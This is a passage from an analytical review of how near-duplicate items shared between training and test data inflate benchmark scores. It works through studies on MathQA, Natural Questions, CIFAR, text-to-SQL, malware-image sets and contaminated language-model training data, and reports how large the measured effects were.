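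Ni and colleagues then made a filtered version. They merged the training and development sets, about 22,000 problems, and removed problems that shared a question template with another. They split the rest into about 6,800 training problems and 700 development problems, so that no template appeared in both. This combines the two remedies described earlier, deleting near-duplicates and splitting by family.

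They mainly wanted to test a training method in which a model also learns from its own correct and partly correct solutions. They applied it to GPT-Neo, an open language model, and compared the results with those of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex received only four solved examples.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Original version | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters, fine-tuned | 1 | 77.6% | 11.7% |
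| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters, fine-tuned | 80 | 84.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 1 | Not reported | 20.7% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 80 | Not reported | 36.2% |
| Codex, four examples | 1 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex, four examples | 80 | 42.0% | 40.0% |

On the original version, the small GPT-Neo beat the fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model, 84.7% to 81.2%, with less than a thousandth of the parameters. GPT-Neo's pretraining included more code, which may have helped. On the filtered version, the small GPT-Neo's first-attempt score fell by 65.9 points, and even a GPT-Neo about 22 times larger solved only 20.7% of the problems.

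### Codex as a check on difficulty

A drop like this could also occur if the filter removed mostly easy problems, because any model would do worse on what was left. Codex helps to test this because it did not train on MathQA-Python's training set for this comparison. Deleting problems from that set could not affect what Codex had learned, so its score should fall only if the filtered test problems are harder.

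Codex's score barely changed. The first-attempt result is weak evidence by itself, because Codex solved only 6% of problems and its score could not have dropped much. The result for 80 attempts is more useful because Codex started at 42%. It lost 2 points, while GPT-Neo lost 56.5. With about 700 problems in the filtered set, a 2-point difference could easily be chance.

Comparing the two models gives a rough range for how much of GPT-Neo's first-attempt drop was not due to harder problems. If harder problems lower every model's score by the same number of points, that part is 65.9 − 1.0 = 64.9 points. If they lower every score by the same proportion, GPT-Neo should have scored 77.6 × 5/6 = 64.7% on the filtered version. It scored 11.7%, which leaves 53 points. Difficulty therefore explains only a small part of the drop, unless the filtered problems were much harder for GPT-Neo than for Codex.

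### Other differences between the versions

The two GPT-Neo scores also come from different parts of the data, the original from the test set and the filtered one from the new development set. Ni and colleagues reported the saved copy of each model with the best first-attempt score. If they chose that copy using the development set, the filtered score is slightly too high and the true drop is slightly larger.

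A bigger problem is that filtering cut the training set from 19,200 problems to 6,800. Models usually do worse with less data, so the score could have fallen even if no test problem had a sibling in training. The training runs were the same length, so the model also went through the filtered set about 235 times, compared with 83 for the original, which could have made it more likely to memorise individual problems.

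However, the deleted problems mostly repeated templates that remained in the training set. The original training and development sets had about 7,500 templates between them, and the filtered training set kept about 6,800. GPT-Neo mainly lost practice on the same templates with different numbers and slightly different wording. It seems unlikely that this practice would have raised its score on unfamiliar templates by most of the 53 points. Training the same model on 6,800 problems picked at random from the original training set would have separated the two effects.

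The scores also fit the audit. Suppose that GPT-Neo solves 11.7% of test problems with no sibling in training. Even if it solved every problem that had one, at least 75% of the original test set would need a sibling for the total to reach 77.6%:

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 11.7 ≈ 77.9

This is within the 68% to 85% range that follows from Miao and colleagues' audit. At 85%, GPT-Neo would have to solve about 89% of the problems with siblings, which is plausible for a model that has seen the right program several times. The agreement is only rough because the audit covered all of MathQA and masked names as well as numbers.

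The 11.7% score is a strict measure because no template in the filtered test set appears in training. Someone using a solver on textbook exercises would often give it familiar templates, so the useful score for them would be somewhere between 11.7% and 77.6%. But 77.6% was far too high as a measure of how well the small GPT-Neo could solve new kinds of problem.

### Use of the split since 2023

The models in these comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the data. The random split is still a problem wherever researchers train on one part of the dataset and test on another.

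Kadlčík and colleagues avoided this overlap when they combined seven maths datasets to train models to use a calculator. They kept MathQA's training problems, discarded its development and test sets, and tested on AQuA after deleting the training problems that overlapped with AQuA's held-out ones. Their models, which had up to 3 billion parameters, scored between 20.8% and 33.5% on AQuA. The GPT-Neo model that scored 77.6% was much smaller, though it was tested on a different task.

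Other researchers have continued to use the unfiltered data. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods of fine-tuning a language model by training only a small number of parameters. The study fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on MathQA's original training set and tested it on the original development set of 4,475 problems. The paper describes no filter for near-duplicates. LoRA, the most successful method, raised the score from 26.8 to 49.4 out of 100. On GSM8K, whose writers were told not to reuse templates, LoRA lowered the score from 79.2 to 69.1.

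Belanec and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning teaches a model the structure of a task but harms longer reasoning. Near-duplicates may have added to the gain on MathQA, though probably by much less than in MathQA-Python, because *PEFT-Bench* treats MathQA as a choice among five options. The correct option for a training problem is usually no help on a near-duplicate, whereas the correct program would work for both. Part of the gain could also come from learning to answer in the required form, since the base score of 26.8 is close to what guessing would give.

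MathQA is also still a standard test for specialised word-problem solvers. For example, *A Diversity-Enhanced Knowledge Distillation Model for Practical Math Word Problem Solving* (2025) includes it among four widely used benchmarks. It is hard to interpret scores from such work without knowing which split the researchers used and whether they filtered it.

The split does less harm when researchers use only the test problems. Nguyen, Hofstee and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Fisher-Guided Compression-Rate Allocation for Large Language Models*, test ways of shrinking language models on seven tasks, including MathQA. They do not fine-tune on MathQA's training set, so near-duplicates there cannot raise the scores unless they were also in the models' original training data. Near-duplicates within the test set still make the scores somewhat less precise.

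## Measured inflation in other benchmarks

Filtering MathQA-Python for near-duplicates cut one small model's score by 65.9 points. On other benchmarks, similar comparisons have found changes ranging from a slight rise to a 70-point drop, partly because the study designs differ. Some researchers compare a model's accuracy on test items that have a close match in the training data with its accuracy on items that don't. Others retrain the model on data with less overlap, or keep the model and replace the duplicated test items with new ones.

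Only retraining measures inflation directly, but it usually also changes the amount of training data. The other designs compare different test items, which may not be equally difficult.

### Test items with and without a match

In their 2020 study of three sets of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues also compared how well several systems answered test questions with and without a paraphrase in the training data. All three sets used random splits and had no exact duplicates. In Natural Questions, annotators found paraphrases for 32.5% of the test questions they checked, with an average of 2.8 paraphrases for each question that had any.

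The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that three systems of the time answered correctly. Fusion-in-Decoder and RAG search Wikipedia before answering, while T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, answers from what it learned in training.

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
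| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5 | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |

T5 was the best of the three on questions with a paraphrase in training and the worst on all the others. If 32.5% of the whole test set had a paraphrase, T5 must have got about 17% of the remaining questions right:

0.325 × 77.2 + 0.675 × 17.1 ≈ 36.6

Its reported score was therefore about 20 points higher than its score on questions without a paraphrase. By the same calculation, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 41.8% on questions without a paraphrase, about 10 points below its reported score.

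These gaps equal the inflation only if the two groups of questions are equally difficult, and they probably aren't. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among questions whose answers never appeared in training. A question about a famous person is likely to be easier even for a system that has never seen a paraphrase of it.

Kambhatla and colleagues replaced the human annotators with an automatic measure, the average cosine similarity between a test item and its five nearest training examples. Across eleven language datasets, this average ranged from 0.52 for a set of yes/no common-sense questions to 0.75 for the news stories in AG News. Text collected from real users tended to score higher than text written for a dataset. Scores also rise with the size of the training set, because more examples make a close match more likely. With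 only 1,000 training examples, AG News scored 0.55.

They then divided the test items by whether the nearest training example had the same label, and compared how accurately RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned on each dataset, classified the two groups.

| Dataset | Task | Nearest label the same | Nearest label different |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Sort news stories by topic | 98.4% | 69.5% |
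| TweetEval | Judge whether a tweet is positive | 97.1% | 83.2% |
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| WinoGrande | Choose the person a sentence refers to | 78.2% | 78.6% |

Having a similar training example did not help on WinoGrande. Its writers produced sentences in pairs that differ by a few words, so the sentence most similar to a test sentence often has a different answer.

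The 29-point gap on AG News is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks, because many of the labels were doubtful. Kambhatla and colleagues read 100 items, from five datasets, whose nearest neighbour had a different label, and judged most of them ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In one case, two almost identical stories reported that the chip maker Intel had doubled its dividend, but the test story was labelled "business" and the training story "science and technology". A model can lose a point on such an item without making a real mistake.

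### Checking whether the remaining items are harder

One way to check for differences in difficulty is to test models that never trained on the dataset. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, did this with a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which models must sort into 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. Of the 40,000 test pages, 35.2% had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

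The 15 models trained on the dataset scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the pages without a match than on the full test. In six comparisons, models that had never trained on it scored between 0.6 points lower and 1.4 points higher on those pages. Larson and Leach conclude that the remaining pages are no harder, so the trained models must have benefited from the duplicates.

This is convincing for models that use the page image. It is weaker for those that use only the text, because two of the four large language models in the comparison also lost more than 2 points without having been trained on the dataset. Some of the text models' losses may therefore come from difficulty.

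About 10.5% of the collection was mislabeled, and after Larson and Leach corrected the labels and retrained the models, the gap shrank to between 0.9 and 3.1 points. That is still large for this benchmark, where only 0.19 points separated two successive versions of one popular model. But removing the duplicated pages left the eight highest-scoring models in the same order.

Duplicates can even lower a score. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched seven image datasets by comparing embeddings and found matches between training and test images in all of them. They also tested two models on naming the objects in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

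OpenCLIP's training data, about 400 million captioned images from the web, contained identical or nearly identical copies of 2,281 of the validation images (4.6%). The model classified 67.7% of these 2,281 images correctly, compared with 53.5% of the rest and 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. Excluding the duplicated images from the validation set would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points because there were so few of them.

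ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's training images, which included matches for 1,680 of the validation images. It got only 62.4% of these right, against 81.0% of the rest, so leaving them out would raise the score here by 0.6 points. Conflicting labels explain the gap. For 868 of the 1,680 images, the matching training image had a different label, and ResNet-50 got only 31.0% of these right, against 96.1% where the labels agreed. The model had probably learned the conflicting labels, although some of these images may also show two objects and be hard to label.

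### Retraining with less overlap

In 2016, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues reduced the overlap in two sets of about 500 word problems by choosing a varied half of each. A smaller dataset usually lowers accuracy by itself, so they also tried a random half. In every case they trained a solver on four-fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest, rotating until every problem had been tested. They used a different solver for each set.

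| Problems used | SimulEq-S | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Random half | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Half with low lexical overlap | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| Half with low template overlap | 59.9% | 67.0% |

On SimulEq-S, the solver's score fell by 1.9 points when the data was halved at random, and by another 6.9 when the half was chosen for low template overlap. The solver worked by finding a matching template in its training data, so it relied heavily on that overlap.

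On SingleEq, low template overlap made almost no difference after controlling for dataset size. This may be because the selection reduced overlap by only 38.5%, compared with 76.8% in SimulEq-S. The solver for SingleEq also built equations piece by piece and relied less on complete templates. Size had the larger effect on SingleEq, although Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues conclude that overlap matters more than size.

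The random half does not control for difficulty. A program that selects for variety will pick unusual problems, which may be harder for any solver. A score based on about 255 problems is also typically off by 3 points by chance. The 3.6-point effect of lexical overlap on SingleEq is therefore weak evidence, while the differences on SimulEq-S are more persuasive.

Splitting by family gives much larger changes. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) studied systems that translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Data was usually split by question, so two questions with the same query could end up in both the training and test sets. They proposed splitting by query instead, which replaces the names and numbers in each query with placeholders and keeps all questions with the same resulting query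 in the same set.

The table shows the accuracy of one neural network, which could copy words from the question into its query.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Split by question | Split by query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 70% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar (academic papers) | 4.2 | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 71% | 20% |
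| Academic (academic papers) | 1.1 | 81% | 74% |

Advising's collection method quickly created families of near-duplicate questions. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues started with questions that students might ask, collected paraphrases from crowdworkers, then swapped in other course names and numbers. A question about who teaches one course next semester could become a differently worded question about another course. Splitting the dataset by question put such copies in both the training and test data.

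A simple system tested how far recall could go by choosing a query template from the training data and filling in the names. It scored 80% on Advising with the split by question, ten points more than the neural network. With the split by query it scored zero, because it cannot produce a kind of query that is not in the training data.

The neural network seems to have learned much the same method. When Advising was split by query, 675 of the network's 705 outputs matched, except for the names, a different query in the dataset.

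The size of the drop also depends on how researchers define a family. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained another system on ATIS and GeoQuery using logical forms, an alternative to SQL, the choice of split made little difference. Logical forms follow the wording of a question more closely than SQL does. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have different logical forms, so a split by logical form can still put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

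Later researchers made the split stricter. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes one that keeps whole databases out of training, so a system has to work with tables it has never seen. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) still splits by template but also masks table and column names, so two queries with the same structure stay on the same side of the split even if they concern different tables.

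A more recent retraining study, *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026), controls better for dataset size. It tested image classifiers that recognise types of malicious software from pictures in which each grey pixel represents one byte of a program. Larson and Leach removed near-duplicate images, split the rest again and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven benchmarks and did not change significantly on the other two.

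They also enlarged a training set with more copies of its own images, which did not make the classifiers more accurate. This suggests that losing redundant copies does little harm by itself, and that accuracy dropped because test images lost their matches in the training set.

### Replacing duplicated test images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of 32×32-pixel photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Barz and Denzler (*Do we train on test data?*, 2019) used a neural network to find the training image nearest to each test image. An annotator then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row.

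"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have duplicates in the training set. Its detailed counts give slightly lower shares, 2.9% and 8.9%. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images matched a training image and 39 matched another test image. In CIFAR-100, the numbers were 891 and 104.

Barz and Denzler replaced all these test images with new ones from the larger collection that both sets came from. They trained six kinds of classifier on the original training data and tested each on the old and new test sets. Results for four of the classifiers appear below.

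| Classifier | CIFAR-10 error, old test | New test | CIFAR-100 error, old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

The error rate rose by 7.7% to 13.7% in relative terms across all six classifiers. The paper's summary describes this as a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy relative to the original performance, but accuracy fell by much less. PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100, for example, rose by 13.7%, from 17.05% to 19.38%, while its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, from 82.95% to 80.62%. The average loss of accuracy was 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100.

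The ranking of the six classifiers stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only WRN and DenseNet changed places. They had been 0.01 percentage points apart, or one image in 10,000, so the swap means little. Barz and Denzler warn that all six were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Smaller classifiers that generalise equally well but memorise less might have looked worse than they were, and researchers may not have published them.

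This design keeps the training data and the model fixed, so a smaller training set cannot explain the drop. However, the replacements need to be of ordinary difficulty. Barz and Denzler followed the original labelling instructions and inspected each new image to try to ensure this, but the replacements seem to have been somewhat harder. ResNet-110 classified 97.1% of the CIFAR-100 images with a training match correctly, and about 72% of the other images. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 points, which implies that it classified only about 62% of the replacements correctly. If the replacements had been as easy as the other images, the drop would have been about 2.3 points.

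### Why inflation varies

Inflation, *d* × (*A* − *B*), cannot exceed *d*, the share of duplicated items, so the few copies of ImageNet images could not have changed a score by much. The difference *A* − *B* depends on the model and the task.

A model gains little from a duplicate if it would have got the item right anyway. On RVL-CDIP, the reported scores imply that a simple classifier based on word counts got about 97% of the duplicated pages right, and LayoutLMv3, a much stronger model, about 98%. On the other pages they got 84.7% and 93.0%, so the weaker model had more to gain from memorizing duplicates. High accuracy without duplicates may also explain why the classifiers lost less than one point on Malimg, one of the malware benchmarks, although a third of its test images had a match in training.

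Models also differ in how much they memorise. Zhang and colleagues measured this, without deleting any data, in models that rate image captions. They divided the training images into five parts and trained five copies of a model, each without a different part. Each image was therefore used to train four copies but not the fifth, and the difference in their scores shows how much training on that image helped. With the same duplicates, a linear model gained 2.1 points and a small neural network gained 8.4.

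Repeating duplicated items in training increases the inflation. That network's 8.4-point gain came from a training set that repeated each duplicated caption 6.4 times on average. It gained only 3.2 points from a different set with a single copy of each. Further passes through the same data have a similar effect. For Pearl, a published caption-rating model, the advantage on duplicated items grew from 2.5 points after the first training pass to 10.4 in later ones. A popular AQuA seed with dozens of replicas could therefore cause more inflation than the same number of replicas spread over many seeds.

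How much duplicates inflate scores also depends on the form of the answer. A model can reuse a MathQA program unchanged on a replica, but the answer to a WinoGrande sentence is often wrong for the sentence most similar to it. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on semantic duplicates raised MuSR scores by up to 22 points, possibly because the model learned a reusable method.

The way a dataset represents its items can also create near-duplicates. In MOTIF, another malware benchmark, 19.7% of the images were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered scores by 10.5 points. When Larson and Leach represented the same programs as lists of measured features, only 2.2% were near-duplicates, and removing them did not lower scores.

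### When real use repeats itself

Some overlap between training and test data may be realistic. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and many people search for the same things. A test with no repeats could therefore underestimate how well a system would serve its users. Allamanis made a similar point about tools for programmers, who often work with the same libraries.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that if a dataset covers everything users will ask about a subject, a split by question fairly tests whether a system can handle new wording. But it doesn't test whether a system that has learned to find a professor's courses, and to find courses that meet on Fridays, can find that professor's Friday courses.

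The argument also holds only if test questions repeat about as often as real users' questions do. In crowdsourced data, the makers largely decide how often questions repeat. Advising has about 22 questions per query because its makers requested paraphrases, and AQuA has replicas because its makers asked workers for similar problems. Neither dataset's repetition rate measures how often a student would encounter the same question twice.

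Where repetition is realistic, researchers can report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar items separately. If *r* is the share of familiar items in real use:

expected accuracy = *r* × accuracy on familiar items + (1 − *r*) × accuracy on unfamiliar items

The table applies this to the 2020 results on Natural Questions. A question counts as familiar if it has a paraphrase in the training set. The calculation assumes that accuracy within each group would stay the same.

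| Share of familiar questions | Fusion-in-Decoder | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 23% |
| 32.5% (as in the test set) | 51% | 37% |
| 60% | 60% | 53% |
| 90% | 68% | 71% |

Fusion-in-Decoder is the better choice unless more than about 81% of questions are familiar. A single score doesn't show this, because it reflects only the share of familiar questions in that test set.

When so many questions are repeated, answering them may not require a neural network. On WebQuestions, another of the three sets that Lewis and colleagues studied, T5 correctly answered 82.1% of the questions that had near-duplicates in the training data, and the researchers' look-up program answered 78.8%.

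## Near-duplicates in language-model training data

In most of the comparisons so far, the overlap was between a benchmark's own training and test problems, so its makers could remove it with a better split. A better split doesn't help with a language model trained on a large share of the web, because the training text may include the page a crowdworker copied a problem from, the seed behind a replica, or the benchmark itself.

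Developers try to delete test problems from the training text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that this can leave paraphrases, pieces of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models, any of which may lead a model to the answer.

### A contest problem with a match on Quora

A new problem can already have a near-duplicate online. After the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (*MathArena*, 2025) searched the web with an AI research tool and found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems.

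Problem 1, which *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reprints as a sample prompt, asks for the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. A question on the website Quora asks in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 without a remainder. This is the same problem with the first step already done. The rest is short:

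9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56

So *b* + 7 must divide 56. Since *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

The match doesn't show that any model's score was inflated. It is not known which models trained on the Quora page, and Balunovic and colleagues say that the eight problems were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. Models can also fail problems that have a match online. A model that solved only those eight would score 27%, but GPT-4o scored 11.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.3%.

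### Filters that match runs of words

The usual filter lists every run of a fixed length in the test problems and deletes any training text that contains one of them. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words to define overlap, and GPT-4's used runs of 50 characters. Long runs rarely match by chance, and a program can look them up quickly even in a huge collection.

However, changing one word breaks every run that includes it. A 25-word sentence has 13 runs of 13 words, and all of them include the middle word, so if that word is replaced, the filter won't match the sentence. The AIME problem and the Quora question share no run longer than two words ("bases b").

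*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K. In the original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. In the reworded version, "She eats three for breakfast every morning" becomes "She consumes three of them for her morning meal". The longest run of words the two versions share, "muffins for her friends", is four words, or 25 characters with the spaces around it, so neither filter would flag the copy.

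A filter that only looks for matching runs of 13 words will miss duplicates of shorter problems, even exact copies. For example, MATH, a collection of competition problems, has the nine-word question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" in its test set and another nine-word question, "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?", in its training set.

Filters that look for shorter runs of matching words catch more copies but also flag more unrelated texts. Yang and colleagues found two different algebra questions with the same four answer options, from "True, True" to "False, True". Counting the option letters, the options form a run of 12 words, so a filter set to 10 words would match the two questions.

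Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published filtering methods for nine models or model families, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Every method the developers described compared wording, using runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 also mentions a filter based on meaning but doesn't explain it. Developers may also do filtering that they haven't described publicly.

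### Training on reworded test problems

To test whether such copies matter, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword whole test sets. They checked each new version with a filter and tried again if the filter caught it. They then trained small open models on the reworded test sets. Besides GSM8K, they used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

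| Benchmark | Model | Before | Trained on reworded test | Trained on original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 14.6% | 86.7% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 13 billion | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| MMLU | Llama 2, 13 billion | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama, 13 billion | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

Training on translated test questions raised scores nearly as much as training on reworded ones. The larger Llama 2 scored 80.9% on the English MMLU test after training on a Chinese version of it.

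The experiment's conditions were extreme, since every test problem had a copy in the training data, and for MMLU the models trained on the copies 16 times. No comparison model was trained on the same number of other problems, so some of the gain may have come from extra training on that kind of problem rather than from the overlap with the test. The experiment shows that copies which pass a filter can greatly inflate a score, but it does not measure how much they do so in normal training.

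Yang and colleagues also tested ways to find the copies. They mixed 100 reworded pairs with 100 random pairs in each of three MMLU subjects and gave each method an F1 score. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the reworded pairs and flags few of the random ones. A filter that looks for shared runs of 10 words scored 0 because it found none of the reworded pairs. Searching by embedding and then asking GPT-4 to judge the closest matches scored between 0.94 and 0.97. Embeddings alone scored up to 0.985, but one embedding model scored only 0.11 on US history, where unrelated questions have similar embeddings.

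They then used the combined method on real training data. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (12.8%). MathInstruct, a collection of maths training data, contained reworded versions of 15.4% of the MATH test set.

Replicas were harder to classify. In one GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The question is the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. A training problem has the same question about the family of Diane, who is 16, with the ages compared when she turns 30. If the person is *a* years old now and will be *t* in the year described, both answers are 2*a* + *t*/2, which gives 50 for Emil's family and 47 for Diane's. GSM8K therefore has replicas across its training and test sets, although its writers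 had instructions not to reuse templates. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on such pairs teaches a model little beyond the pattern, but they leave open whether to call it contamination.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched much more text, in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. They computed embeddings for about 350 million texts, made up of 1% of the data from the model's first stage of training and all the data from its later stages. They compared these with MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. For each test problem, they took about 100 of the closest texts in each part of the data and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether any was a semantic duplicate.

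They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems. These figures are from a revised version of their paper; an earlier version gave 78% for CodeForces. The table shows the kinds of duplicates they found.

| Relation of the training text to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
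| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Opposite task with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group is closer to a shared template than to a copied problem, so a stricter definition would give a much lower figure for CodeForces. Some of the other matches are also loose. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two are equivalent if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the training text doesn't include this step, so a model would still have to think of it.

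None of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data for shared runs of words. The duplicates that remained were mostly ones that such filters miss.

The judge model also made mistakes. People labelled a small sample of pairs, and the judge rated each pair ten times. When the training text posed a more general task than the test problem, the judge missed the duplicate 30% of the time for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly called unrelated pairs duplicates 4.5% of the time for MBPP and never for CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that they probably undercounted duplicates.

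The share of problems with at least one duplicate is less certain, because a single false alarm is enough to count a problem. With an error rate of 4.5%, a judge that checks 100 unrelated texts has a 99% chance of flagging at least one. This hardly matters for MBPP, since the closest matches included duplicates for 90% of its problems. For CodeForces, they included duplicates for only 28%, and the rest of the counted problems had matches only further down the list. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce at least one false match in 100 texts 39% of the time, and a sample of 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs is too small to rule out such a rate. A second round of judging probably removed some false matches.

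The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. The copies were in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training, during which its ZebraLogic score rose 4.5 points, from 28.4% to 32.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies, but that stage of training may also have improved the model's reasoning in other ways. Either way, the gain is small for a model that had trained on about half of the test puzzles.

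### The effect of semantic duplicates on scores

For a more direct measurement, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark on a related subject: True Detective (mystery stories) for MuSR, ARC Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The scores without extra training are for the whole benchmark.

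| Benchmark | Extra training data | Problems with duplicates | Other problems | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
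| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases with new names and clue order | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| MBPP | None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on problems with no duplicates in the training data, while its control score barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model gets better at one benchmark's kind of problem but not at related tasks.

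The other two benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Semantic duplicates had almost no effect on the ZebraLogic score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost 9 points. The researchers suggest that the altered puzzles and their worked solutions had become too different from the test. Half the puzzles had also been in Olmo 3's earlier training data, which makes the results harder to interpret.

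Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, so the model learned something that carried over to another benchmark. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the training solutions with a comment explaining each line, which may be good programming practice in general.

The control tests are also weak. Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on True Detective, so a flat score there could mean the test was too hard to show an improvement. ARC Challenge has little in common with logic grids. Spiesberger and colleagues describe the flat scores as only weak evidence that the gains did not transfer.

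The worked solutions also contributed to the MuSR gain. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote them, scores 91.6% on MuSR. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, the gain was about 16 points rather than 20.

### A realistic rate of duplication

Fine-tuning only on duplicates is unlike normal training, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the rate of duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts to an MBPP problem were semantic duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated this after replacing 500 of the examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR problems, four per problem. The other 125 problems had no duplicates. Training went through the data ten times.

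| Model | Test problems | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | With duplicates | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Others | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | With duplicates | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Others | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
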